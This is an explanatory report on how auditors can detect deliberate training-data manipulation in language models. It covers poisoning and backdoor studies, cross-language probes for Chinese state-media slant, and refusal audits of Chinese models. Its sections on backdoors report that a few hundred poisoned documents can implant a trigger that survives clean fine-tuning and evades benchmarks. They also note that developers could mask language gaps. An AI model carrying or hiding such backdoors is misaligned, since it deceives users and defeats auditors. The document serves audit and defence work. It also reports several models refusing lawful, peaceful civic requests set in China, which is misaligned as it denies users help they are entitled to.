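# Detecting deliberate training data manipulation from a model's outputs and weights alone

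## What counts as deliberate manipulation, and what can an outsider see?

A large language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next token (a word or word fragment) is. It learns to do this from training data, usually trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code, which few developers publish. Training data manipulation means choosing, removing, adding or altering training data to produce a particular, undisclosed behaviour. For example, a company might remove articles critical of a government, or an employee might secretly add a few hundred documents that praise a product. Regulators, customers and researchers who suspect manipulation can usually examine only the finished model, and often only through a chat window.

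### How data becomes behaviour

Developers train a model in two phases. The first, pretraining, is long and expensive. A training program goes through an enormous text collection and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next in the text slightly more probable. This produces a base model, which continues a text much as its training texts would have continued. The second phase, post-training, is far smaller and shapes how the model answers people. Typically, the developer has the model imitate sample answers, then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, then rewards answers that a program can check. The weights don't record which document changed which number, so an auditor cannot read the training data directly from them.

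Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few model families with a fully public training process. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olmo 3*. They began with 252.6 billion web documents and removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages without English text. This cut the total by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. They then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, as scored by a classifier (a small program that sorts text) that they had trained to prefer documents resembling a set of chat transcripts and plain-language explanations. Finally, they trained many small models on different mixtures of these documents and used the results to choose the mixture they expected to work best.

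This kind of selection and filtering is called curation, and every developer does it because most of the raw web is duplicates and junk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes starting from 245 billion raw pages and filtering them with rules and classifiers. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports adding a classifier to detect "policy-prohibited data" in web text. Such a classifier works the same way whether the policy prohibits bomb recipes or criticism of a ruling party.

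Purpose and disclosure, rather than the technical operation, separate manipulation from ordinary curation. Olmo's English-only filter surely makes the model worse at French, but the developers announced the filter and its aim is clear. A position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, makes a similar distinction. Under its definition, a model has a secret loyalty if its outputs advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has told operators, auditors or users. If the developer openly documents the same favouritism, the loyalty is overt and the public can scrutinise it.

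### Four causes of a slanted answer

If a chatbot gives an oddly flattering answer about a government, the simplest explanation is that the developer trained it in good faith on web text that was already slanted. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training dataset built from web crawls, for long word sequences shared with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have taken in most of the material. They compare the mechanism to poisoning but add that it "does not necessarily require intent".

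The slant may instead come from the developer's own choice of data, such as a filter that removes one side of a dispute, a mixture that repeats favoured sources, or post-training examples whose answers all take the same position. This can be manipulation or an unnoticed side effect, since a filter for "quality" or "safety" may remove more of one viewpoint than another without anyone intending it.

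In poisoning, by contrast, a third party or an insider inserts examples into the training data to implant a behaviour that the developer or user does not want or know of. Often the aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, which can be a word, phrase, topic or situation. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 documents reliably implanted a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another word for weights), while 100 documents did not. The larger models were trained on far more clean text, but this did not protect them. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues took models through the whole training process, from a pretraining collection with 0.1% poisoned text to a finished software agent. The backdoor survived post-training on entirely clean data.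 The poisoned base models scored within one point of unpoisoned ones on ordinary benchmarks, so a routine capability test would not have revealed the backdoor.

Both groups poisoned their own models. The best-documented candidate for deliberate poisoning outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the network's content appeared in Common Crawl, the public web archive from which most developers draw, and concludes that its operators almost certainly meant to influence language models. The network's pages may look much like other partisan pages. The publisher's purpose makes them poison rather than merely slanted text, and that purpose leaves no separate mark on a model trained on them.

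Finally, the cause may lie outside the weights. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before the user's message. The Decoder (2025) noted that the company had given the same explanation for an incident in February. According to the company statement quoted by IT-Online, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". On xAI's account, somebody slanted the answers on purpose without manipulating the training data.

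System prompts are only one such layer. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) also lists output filters, web search, stored user preferences and hidden reasoning steps. A person who can only use the finished service cannot tell which part of it produced a given answer. The researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and they know of no reliable way to solve it without the provider's cooperation.

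### Three claims an audit can make

An auditor may claim that a model behaves oddly, that its training data caused this behaviour, or that someone intended it. People easily move from one claim to the next, but each needs its own evidence. The Chinese media case can be used to examine all three.

There is good evidence that commercial models answer questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues report on the study's companion website that nine annotators in a blinded comparison judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 75.3% of pairs. The comparison does not establish the cause of this difference, since Chinese-language writing might be more favourable to China than English writing even without official influence.

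Waight and colleagues tested whether training data could cause the slant by giving copies of Llama 2 13B, a model with downloadable weights and little Chinese in its training, additional pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the state, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web text. All three sets made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After only 6,400 scripted documents, the retrained model's answer was more favourable than the original's almost 80% of the time. This shows that training on scripted news can produce a pro-government slant. However, the experiment used a small open model, and extending the result to a commercial model with secret training data is an inference. The team supports that inference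 with further studies because, they write, "No single piece of evidence is decisive on its own".

The behaviour is real and the data very probably contributes to it, but this evidence doesn't support accusing the companies that built the commercial models of deliberate manipulation. Chinese officials certainly meant to shape what people read. However, Waight and colleagues believe that the influence on language models has so far been indirect and unintentional, and the developers seem only to have collected text that was easy to get. Any accusation of intent also has to specify whose intent, because a state that scripts its newspapers, a webmaster who copies them and an engineer who sets a filter have different aims, and all three may contribute to a single slanted answer.

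### What each level of access allows

How far an outsider can investigate any of these claims depends a good deal on what they can access. Four levels of access matter most for questions about training data.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Ask the same thing in many wordings and languages and compare the answers | Whether a slant comes from the weights or from a prompt or filter around them |
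| Token probabilities | Measure how strongly the model favours one wording over another, including wordings it would seldom produce | The model's internal activity and, on a hosted service, the effect of hidden prompts |
| Weights | Run a fixed copy without hidden prompts, inspect its internal activity, retrain it | The state of the model before the suspect training |
| Weights plus the base model | Compare the two and find what fine-tuning changed | Any slant that both models took from pretraining |

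An outsider with black-box access can only query a model, while one with white-box access has its weights and can see its internal activity. Papers define these categories differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places token probabilities in a grey-box category between the two. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access as having a service's logs and prompts without its weights, and includes the training data in white-box access. The table in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists training data separately, as "outside-the-box" access. This division seems more useful for auditors, who may well have a model's weights but know nothing about its training data.

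An auditor who sees only a model's answers also has to consider that the model may change, since providers update hosted models, sometimes without announcement. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers, given to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023 and to updated versions that June, in which scores shifted by as much as 60%. An auditor may be unable to reproduce an odd answer a few months later, and the earlier version may no longer exist.

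Token probabilities give a finer measurement. Two models may both decline to criticise a politician, but one may give the critical sentence a probability just below that of the polite one, while the other gives it almost none. Asking the model to state its probabilities is no substitute, because the numbers it writes may not match the ones it computes. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now retired, whose provider let users look up the probability of any token they chose.

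An auditor who has the weights doesn't have to worry about hidden prompts or silent updates, but may still lack the training data. Many questions about the effects of that data can't be answered without the data itself or saved copies of the model from earlier in training. Having the base model helps with part of this, because subtracting its weights from the finished model's leaves only what changed during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). But comparing the two models can mislead. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poison was in the pretraining text, yet the backdoor hardly showed in the base model and emerged only after clean fine-tuning had taught the model the format of a conversation. An auditor who compared only the two models' behaviour would have wrongly blamed the fine-tuning data.

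Often there is no base model for comparison. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the developers of Qwen 3 32B, a widely used Chinese model, released its weights but not its base model. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore assume that a realistic auditor has the weights and a behaviour to worry about, but not the training data, a trusted reference model or knowledge of the trigger.

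Even this is optimistic for the leading commercial models, because outside auditors mostly get black-box access, and only at the developer's discretion. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried it out in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

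More access helps some audits more than others. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model each could see. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had replaced a model's real response with another. More queries and a larger auditing network mattered more than access for estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. In detecting lies in the replies of four large language models, seeing one internal layer made the crucial difference, and further access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lies. They did not test for slanted training data, so the relative value of access may differ there.

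### Error rates and the rule of three

An auditor's test will sometimes be wrong, whatever access the auditor has. The false-positive rate is the share of unmanipulated models, documents or inputs that the test wrongly flags. The base rate is how common manipulation is among the models tested. If manipulation is very rare, even a good test can produce mostly false accusations. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is if the accusation is true than if it is false. If a test flags 90% of manipulated models and 5% of clean ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18.

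Estimating any of these requires clean cases for comparison. The best is a matched control, a model or prompt identical to the suspect one except for the feature under test. The unscripted news in the Llama experiment was such a control, since it covered the same topics and dates as the scripted news and differed in who wrote it. Hughes and colleagues trained a clean counterpart for every configuration of poisoned model in their collection. An auditor of a commercial model cannot do that and has to use matched prompts instead, such as the same question about a comparable politician in another country.

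Clean cases are expensive, so studies often report few of them, and a result such as "no false alarms" can sound stronger than it is. If the true false-positive rate is p, the probability of no false alarms in n independent clean cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, so this limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for complications that have not yet happened, in samples of more than 30 patients.

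A test that flags none of 60 clean models could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 clean models with no false alarms, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. The models must also be independent of one another and resemble those the auditor will meet in practice. Sixty fine-tuned copies of one base model may all pass for the same reason, so the result may be weak evidence about a different family. A test that caught every manipulated model and flagged none of 60 clean ones would seem to have an infinite likelihood ratio, but the ratio could be as low as 20 because the false-positive rate could still be 5%.

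## Can differences between languages reveal slanted training data?

Researchers can test a commercial model with matched prompts by asking it the same question in two languages and measuring how the answers differ, which is called a cross-lingual consistency probe. The developer and the weights stay the same, so if the answers are favourable to a government in Chinese and critical of it in English, there is reason to suspect that the difference comes from the text used to train the model in each language.

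### Why the language of a question matters

Chinese and English text share almost no tokens, so training a model on a Chinese article about China's parliament mostly changes what it predicts after other Chinese words. Some of the change carries over to English, because models also learn which expressions in different languages correspond. Waight and colleagues cite research that found groups of weights that matter mainly for one family of languages. In other work they cite, a model's factual answers agreed more between languages that shared more vocabulary.

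Their own retraining experiment shows the same thing. They trained Llama 2 13B on scripted news in simplified Chinese, then asked it 144 questions about China in several other languages. Its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government, most in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less so in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. The English answers also shifted this way, but less than the Chinese ones.

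This leakage makes English an imperfect baseline. If Chinese propaganda also makes a model's English answers slightly more favourable, the gap between the two languages understates the propaganda's effect. Waight and colleagues still consider English a reasonable baseline because it dominates most training datasets and models seem to rely on it internally even when working in another language.

### Running the comparison

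Their audit of commercial models followed a procedure that would suit other suspected slants too:

1. Write questions about the suspected subject, and matching questions about subjects that the slant should not affect. Waight and colleagues filled templates such as "Is X a good leader?" and "Is X a dictator?" with names from six countries. Mixing friendly and hostile wordings prevents a model that agrees with everything from looking biased.
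2. Ask the model each question in both languages.
3. Translate each answer into the other language. This gives two versions of every pair, one entirely in English and one entirely in Chinese.
4. Show judges one version of the pair, without telling them which answer began in which language, and ask which answer is more favourable to the subject.
5. Calculate how often the judges choose the answer that began in Chinese, and compare this share with the 50% that guessing would produce.
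6. Repeat the calculation for the control subjects.

If language makes no difference, annotators should choose the Chinese-language answer about 50% of the time, with a standard error of at most √(0.25/n) for n independent questions. The 75.3% mentioned earlier comes from a preregistered trial in which annotators compared GPT-3.5's answers to 70 questions about China. For 70 questions, the standard error is at most 6 percentage points, so the result is more than four standard errors above chance. On 191 questions unrelated to China, the annotators chose the Chinese-language answer 52.8% of the time, which is within one standard error of chance.

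The control questions are needed because Chinese answers might be more polite than English ones in general, or might sound warmer in translation. Either effect would have raised the second figure as well as the first. But the controls cannot rule out that Chinese political vocabulary in particular sounds warmer. The formula also treats the questions as independent, although many come from the same template, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the formula gives.

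### Following scripted news into the models

A difference between languages is not enough to establish its cause, so Waight and colleagues made this trial one of six linked studies, starting with the training data. They first assembled 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They compared these two collections, which they call state-coordinated media, with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX.

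The comparison scored pairs of documents on the five-word sequences they shared, from 0 for none to 1 for identical documents. The team counted a score of 0.2 or above as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of the weakest matches, those scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 85.6% of them and the other in 94.8%. The 1.64% mentioned earlier amounts to 3.1 million matching documents. The share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that named political leaders or institutions, depending on the name, and stayed close to the overall rate among documents about soccer or the weather. Only 0.13% of all documents matched Chinese Wikipedia under the same test.

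Unlike CulturaX, the training data of commercial models is not public, so for the second study the team selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase and counted near-exact completions. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the general web.

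To check whether political slogans are just easy to guess, the team looked up the same openings in a sample of CulturaX. The state phrases had more varied continuations than the comparison phrases, so they should have been harder to complete. The models had probably seen this wording in training, but stricter conditions must be met before a completed phrase proves that a particular document was used.

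The third study was the Llama experiment with scripted news, unscripted news and random web text. The team trained Llama on up to 64,000 documents from each set and saved a copy of the model after every 6,400. They gave each copy the same short training in answering questions, almost all of it in English, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a Llama model that had received only the question-answering training. The win rate of almost 80% after 6,400 scripted documents comes from these comparisons.

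The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" illustrate such a win. The original model and the one retrained on general web text both said yes. The model retrained on unscripted news said no and described a hybrid system, and the one retrained on scripted news said that China is a democratic country.

Two features of this design limit what it can establish about commercial models. The propaganda came last in the retrained models' training, and text from late in training tends to affect a model more. The scripted and unscripted articles were matched only on year, length and broad topics such as local politics, so some differences in subject matter remained. But the result held when the team repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1.

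The fourth study again tested commercial models. Besides the human trial, it included a larger audit of 828 questions about six countries, with another language model as judge. On China, the judge rated the Chinese-language answer more favorable in 68.8% of pairs for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger model in each family had the larger gap. Questions about the United States and Britain produced no clear pattern, but several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. That would fit training on Chinese state media, though ordinary Chinese writing may also describe those countries more favorably.

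Questions written by researchers may not resemble the questions users ask. The fifth study therefore took 822 questions from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. Again, every model tested gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

Finally, the team looked beyond China to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked models about 134 questions per country, in that language and in English. In countries with the least free press, according to the World Press Freedom Index, models tended to be more favourable to the country in its own language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers differed little between the two languages or were more critical in the national language.

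The pattern mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the baseline. It generally disappeared when the questions were about the United States, so speakers of these languages do not get more flattering answers about every country. This last study is correlational, though, and Turkmenistan and Sweden differ in many ways besides press freedom, including how much independent writing exists online in their languages.

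### Repeating the audit on newer models

The paper's main audits used models from 2024 or earlier, so the team repeated three of the studies for its companion website. *Model Audit* covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of Grok, using the same 828 questions and a panel of six judge models. All nine answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* reports that where the press is less free, models still favour governments more in the national language.

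According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer and larger models also complete more of the state-media phrases. This increase is harder to interpret than the result within each model because, unlike the paper's models, the newer models received an explicit instruction to continue the text without comment and had room for longer answers.

The original audit sent refusals to the judge like any other answer. They usually lost, which made the language in which the model refused look more hostile. The replication instead dropped every question that a model refused in either language, which removed 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. This makes the remaining comparisons cleaner, but it may also discard the topics a developer has restricted most tightly, so an auditor should probably also report refusals separately for each language.

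### A slant that is equal in both languages

The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro also show a more serious weakness. A probe measures only the difference between the slants in two languages, which can be small when both slants are large. On questions about China, the model's English answers were already strongly favourable to China. They praised the fairness of China's legal system, for example, and used the phrase "whole-process people's democracy" for its form of government. Its Chinese answer won only 59% of the comparisons, so the model looks almost even-handed by this measure.

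The remedy in *Cross-Model Audit* is to compare different models in the same language. It treats each of the nine models in each of the two languages as a competitor, which gives 18 competitors, and places them on a single scale with a Bradley-Terry model, a method also used to rank chess players. Each competitor i has a strength s, and the probability that judges find its answer more favourable than that of competitor j is

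P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Some invented numbers show why this helps. If a model had a strength of 40 in Chinese and 28 in English, its Chinese answers would beat its English answers in 40/68, or 59%, of comparisons. For a model with strengths of 1 and 0.25, the figure would be 80%. The second model has the larger language gap, but the first is far more favourable to the government in both languages. On the actual scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as most pro-China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model.

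Waight and colleagues had already found something similar in the original paper when they compared an older DeepSeek model, R1, directly with GPT-4o. The judge rated R1's answer as more favourable to China for 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese.

However, this comparison measures models against each other, and their average is not neutral. The scale would not show a slant that all nine shared. One of the two judges for this ranking was also a DeepSeek model.

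Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss a slant that is the same in all of them, so it is better suited to finding accidental slant than deliberate slant. A developer who wants favourable answers about a government presumably wants them in every language, and can use post-training to get them, while a slant absorbed from web text tends to follow the language of that text. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could also hide the gap between languages by translating questions behind the scenes or by extensive fine-tuning, which would leave the underlying influence in place. The political scientists Pan and Xu use language differences to help separate restrictions that regulators require from bias that models absorb.

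### Translation, judges and other sources of error

Translation may create part of a measured gap between languages, because the two versions of a question can carry different connotations and models respond strongly to loaded words. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an August 2026 audit of Persian answers about Iran, asked about the same topics in the state's vocabulary and in the opposition's. When models used their own search engines, the change in vocabulary moved the average answer by 0.67 to 1.08 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Both wordings were in Persian, so a translator could create an apparent language gap just by picking the more official of two synonyms.

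Translating the answers can also change their tone, but having two versions of each pair provides some protection. The translated answer is the Chinese one in the English version and the English one in the Chinese version. If judges simply like or dislike translated prose, their bias favours opposite answers in the two versions and largely cancels out when the auditor averages the results.

Judges make mistakes too, and a language model used as a judge may make the same mistake thousands of times. Waight and colleagues corrected for this with a random sample of pairs that three human assistants had also judged. In its simplest form, the correction is

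corrected share = judge's share in all pairs + (human share − judge's share) in the sample.

If the judge chose the Chinese answer in 84% of all pairs, but chose it 3 percentage points more often than the humans did in the sample, the corrected share would be 81%. The correction changed little in the actual data, but it does not remove errors that the human judges also made.

Political questionnaires are an especially risky basis for comparing languages. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families the Political Compass Test, in which respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements. They sampled 300 combinations of language (14 in all), instructions, answer format and other details. Language changed the models' political coordinates significantly, but so did the phrasing of the instructions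 and the answer format. They conclude that the differences between languages reflect drift in the measurement rather than distinct cultural reasoning.

They also found that random answers average out to the centre of the compass. A model that handles a language poorly could therefore look more centrist in it than in English, even if its political leaning is the same in both. The control topics in Waight and colleagues' design partly guard against this, because poor command of a language should also affect the answers on those topics.

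Many chatbots also search the web before answering, which introduces text that was never in the training data. Gazzetta withdrew two earlier reports after discovering that the testing platform had silently given some models a third-party search engine. In the new audit, the average scores of seven models differed by at most about 0.08 points when all used the same search index. The scores of the five models tested with their own search differed by up to 0.20 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched for only 21% of the Persian questions but 54% of the same questions in English. A difference between its Persian and English answers might therefore come from current web results rather than from the training data.

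An auditor interested in training data should therefore switch search off where possible. The auditor must also ask each question several times, since between 4% and 21% of Gazzetta's questions received a different score on a second run, depending on the model and search engine.

### Whose slant does the gap reflect?

A gap that remains after an auditor has dealt with all of this may not justify suspecting the developer, even if the developer is Chinese and the answers favour China. The clearest evidence for this comes from models that interpret images. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models, seven from China and two from elsewhere (Pixtral 12B and Llama 3.2 11B Vision). They ran 21,708 trials, half in Chinese and half in English. Most asked the model to describe a politically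 sensitive image.

Two AI judges marked whether each answer advanced the Chinese government's official narrative, for example by presenting detention facilities in Xinjiang as vocational training centres. On a sample of 200 trials, their labels agreed with the majority of three human experts 89.2% of the time. Asking in Chinese rather than English roughly tripled the odds that an answer advanced the narrative, and the effect held in all nine models. If the rate in English were 10%, tripling the odds would make it 25% in Chinese, since odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9.

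Two non-Chinese models are a small sample, but the commercial audits had similar results. Seven of the nine models in the replication came from American companies, and these were also more favourable to China in Chinese. If nearly every model has this gap, finding it in one more is almost no evidence that its developer manipulated the data (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). A gap much larger than those of comparable models would be stronger evidence, although it could still come from a larger share of ordinary Chinese web text in the training data.

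Yang and colleagues also found that, regardless of language, models from Chinese developers were 1.6 to 3.2 times as likely as the others to use state-aligned framing, depending on the judge. This is a better reason to investigate particular developers than a difference between languages, but it could reflect their choice of data, later alignment training, or both. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while state-aligned framing rose, so an auditor who counted only refusals would have recorded an improvement. The four models differed in size and partly in design, which may account for some of the change.

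Open training collections show how a gap between languages can arise without a developer intending it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted pages from known state media outlets in FineWeb, a large filtered web collection. These made up 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, but only 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese pages. The Chinese figure is far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX, largely because they counted copied wording wherever it appeared, while Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites.

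State media here includes independent public broadcasters, which supply all of the 7.7% found in Norwegian Nynorsk. In Uyghur, however, state-controlled outlets account for 58.5% of the state media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages. A developer who collects Uyghur web pages with no political aim will still train on a great deal of government-controlled news.

Controlled outlets' share of the English-language state media pages in the crawls also rose, from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest rise to publishers blocking web crawlers, which removed far more pages from independent outlets than from controlled ones. State media made up only 0.19% of English pages by 2025, so the effect on a model may be slight. But a developer could apply the same filter to each year's crawl and still take in a different balance of sources.

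The rest of the English web is not politically neutral either. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines training data for three open model families, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. In samples from six datasets, a classifier labelled 1.66 to 6.29 times as many documents left-leaning as right-leaning. The classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in tests, so missed documents do not explain the imbalance. Mislabelled neutral documents might explain some of it, because more than 90% of the text in every dataset was neutral and even a low error rate there would produce many false labels.

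Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the stances in the training data correlated strongly with those of the models trained on it (r = 0.88). Eight issues is a small sample and a correlation does not establish a cause, but most of the base models already showed the relationship, so post-training alone is unlikely to have produced it. A test that compares a model's answers across languages therefore can't treat the English answer as neutral. If a model is more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, some of the difference may come from hostility in English-language text rather than from Chinese propaganda.

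Differences between languages can also come from text that hardly anyone would object to. In a smaller study of national vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public-health communication influences models too, and that the effect depends on how closely a language is tied to a single country. A health ministry that publishes consistent advice in its national language may therefore produce a language gap much as a propaganda department does.

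## How can an intended restriction be told from an absorbed bias?

A slant that a model absorbed from its training text should reflect the languages and sources of that text, while a restriction that a developer chose should reflect the developer's reasons, such as a law or an owner's wishes. Most attempts to distinguish the two have used refusals, which are easier to count than slanted wording and are often trained into models on purpose.

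A refusal can still have an innocent cause. The model may be cautious about every sensitive subject, may know nothing about the topic, or may have learned to avoid it from censored web text. A filter may also have blocked an answer that the model would have given. Studies differ in which of these explanations they can rule out.

### Comparing developers under different laws

China suits this kind of study because its government has published its requirements for AI providers. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. Providers must also use lawful training data and prevent prohibited content through screening and retraining. A Chinese developer therefore has a known motive for restricting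 certain topics, and could comply through the training data, later training or a filter.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models, four from China and five from the United States, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They aimed for 100 conversations with each model, asking every question once per conversation in random order. They counted a short answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

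BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave more completely wrong answers, about 8% to 22% compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

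Chinese and American developers differ in many ways besides the laws they work under, so Pan and Xu made three further comparisons, beginning with language. If the models had learned to refuse from Chinese text, they should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. All the models did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Chinese-language text may therefore explain part of the gap, but it seems unable to explain all of it. The comparison is imperfect because habits learned in one language partly carry over to another, as the retraining experiment by Waight and colleagues showed.

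Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, listed in their supplement, on topics including Xi Jinping, the law against domestic violence and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Chinese and American models differed much less on these. General caution, weaker technology or different customers should have affected these questions too, so none of those factors explains the gap on the full set well.

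The topic comparison does less to rule out ignorance as the reason a model declines to answer. Pan and Xu searched Baidu, a censored search engine, to confirm that information was available on their less sensitive topics. Those topics are therefore also well covered on the Chinese web. A model that declined to answer because it had seen little text about a topic could produce a similar result, at least in Chinese.

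Finally, Pan and Xu compared models released before and after the 2023 rules took effect. The Chinese models released afterwards refused far more often, while the American models changed little. Pan and Xu treat this comparison as only suggestive, because ChatGLM was the only Chinese model from before the rules and its academic origins may also explain its low refusal rate.

Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. Its results still make deliberate restriction the most plausible explanation for much of the gap, because the developers had a motive and the obvious alternatives fit the results badly. But counting refusals does not reveal whether the restriction comes from the training data or from a filter. Developers may use either method. In a 2025 report that Pan and Xu quote, the Chinese regulator credited BaiChuan with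 dropping "questionable data sources" from its training data and the company 360 with filtering sensitive content more accurately.

Even an intended restriction can have unintended effects. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

### Changing only the country

Comparisons between groups of developers depend heavily on which models are in each group. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared four Chinese models with four American ones on harmful political requests and on similarly harmful non-political ones. The difference in refusal rates between the groups was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests. However, dividing the eight models into two groups at random would produce a result at least that large about 24% of the time,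 and the difference vanished without GPT-4o and Gemini.

Their better test compares each model with itself. They wrote requests from an ordinary citizen who wants help with a lawful, peaceful activity, and changed only the names of the cities and the government. A user might want to organise a sit-in about campus speech rules in Chongqing and Changsha, in Boston and Denver, or in the invented towns of Mapleton and Springdale. There were 72 requests for each kind of place, covering 18 policy topics. The refusal rates of the Chinese models for requests in English were:

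| Model | Set in China | Set abroad | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | 38 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | 79 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | 74 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | 58 |

DeepSeek's percentages correspond to 65 refusals out of 72 for China and 8 out of 72 for other countries, so in at least 57 pairs (65 − 8) the model refused the Chinese version and helped with the foreign one. General caution or an inability to plan a petition can't explain this, since the model gave the same help for other cities. Averaged over the four models, the refusal rate was 28.5% for invented towns, close to the 24.0% for real foreign cities and far below the 86.1% for Chinese ones, so the mere presence of a place name doesn't explain the refusals either.

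The American models complicate the picture. They refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad, although no Chinese regulator had approved them. Perhaps their training made them wary of helping users who might be arrested. Whatever the reason, some sensitivity to China is evidently common and cannot count as a sign of Chinese censorship. Subtracting the American gap from the Chinese one gives

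(86.1 − 24.0) − (22.9 − 0.0) = 39.2 points.

This is a rough estimate of how much is left to be explained by causes specific to Chinese developers, because four models on each side are too few for a precise one.

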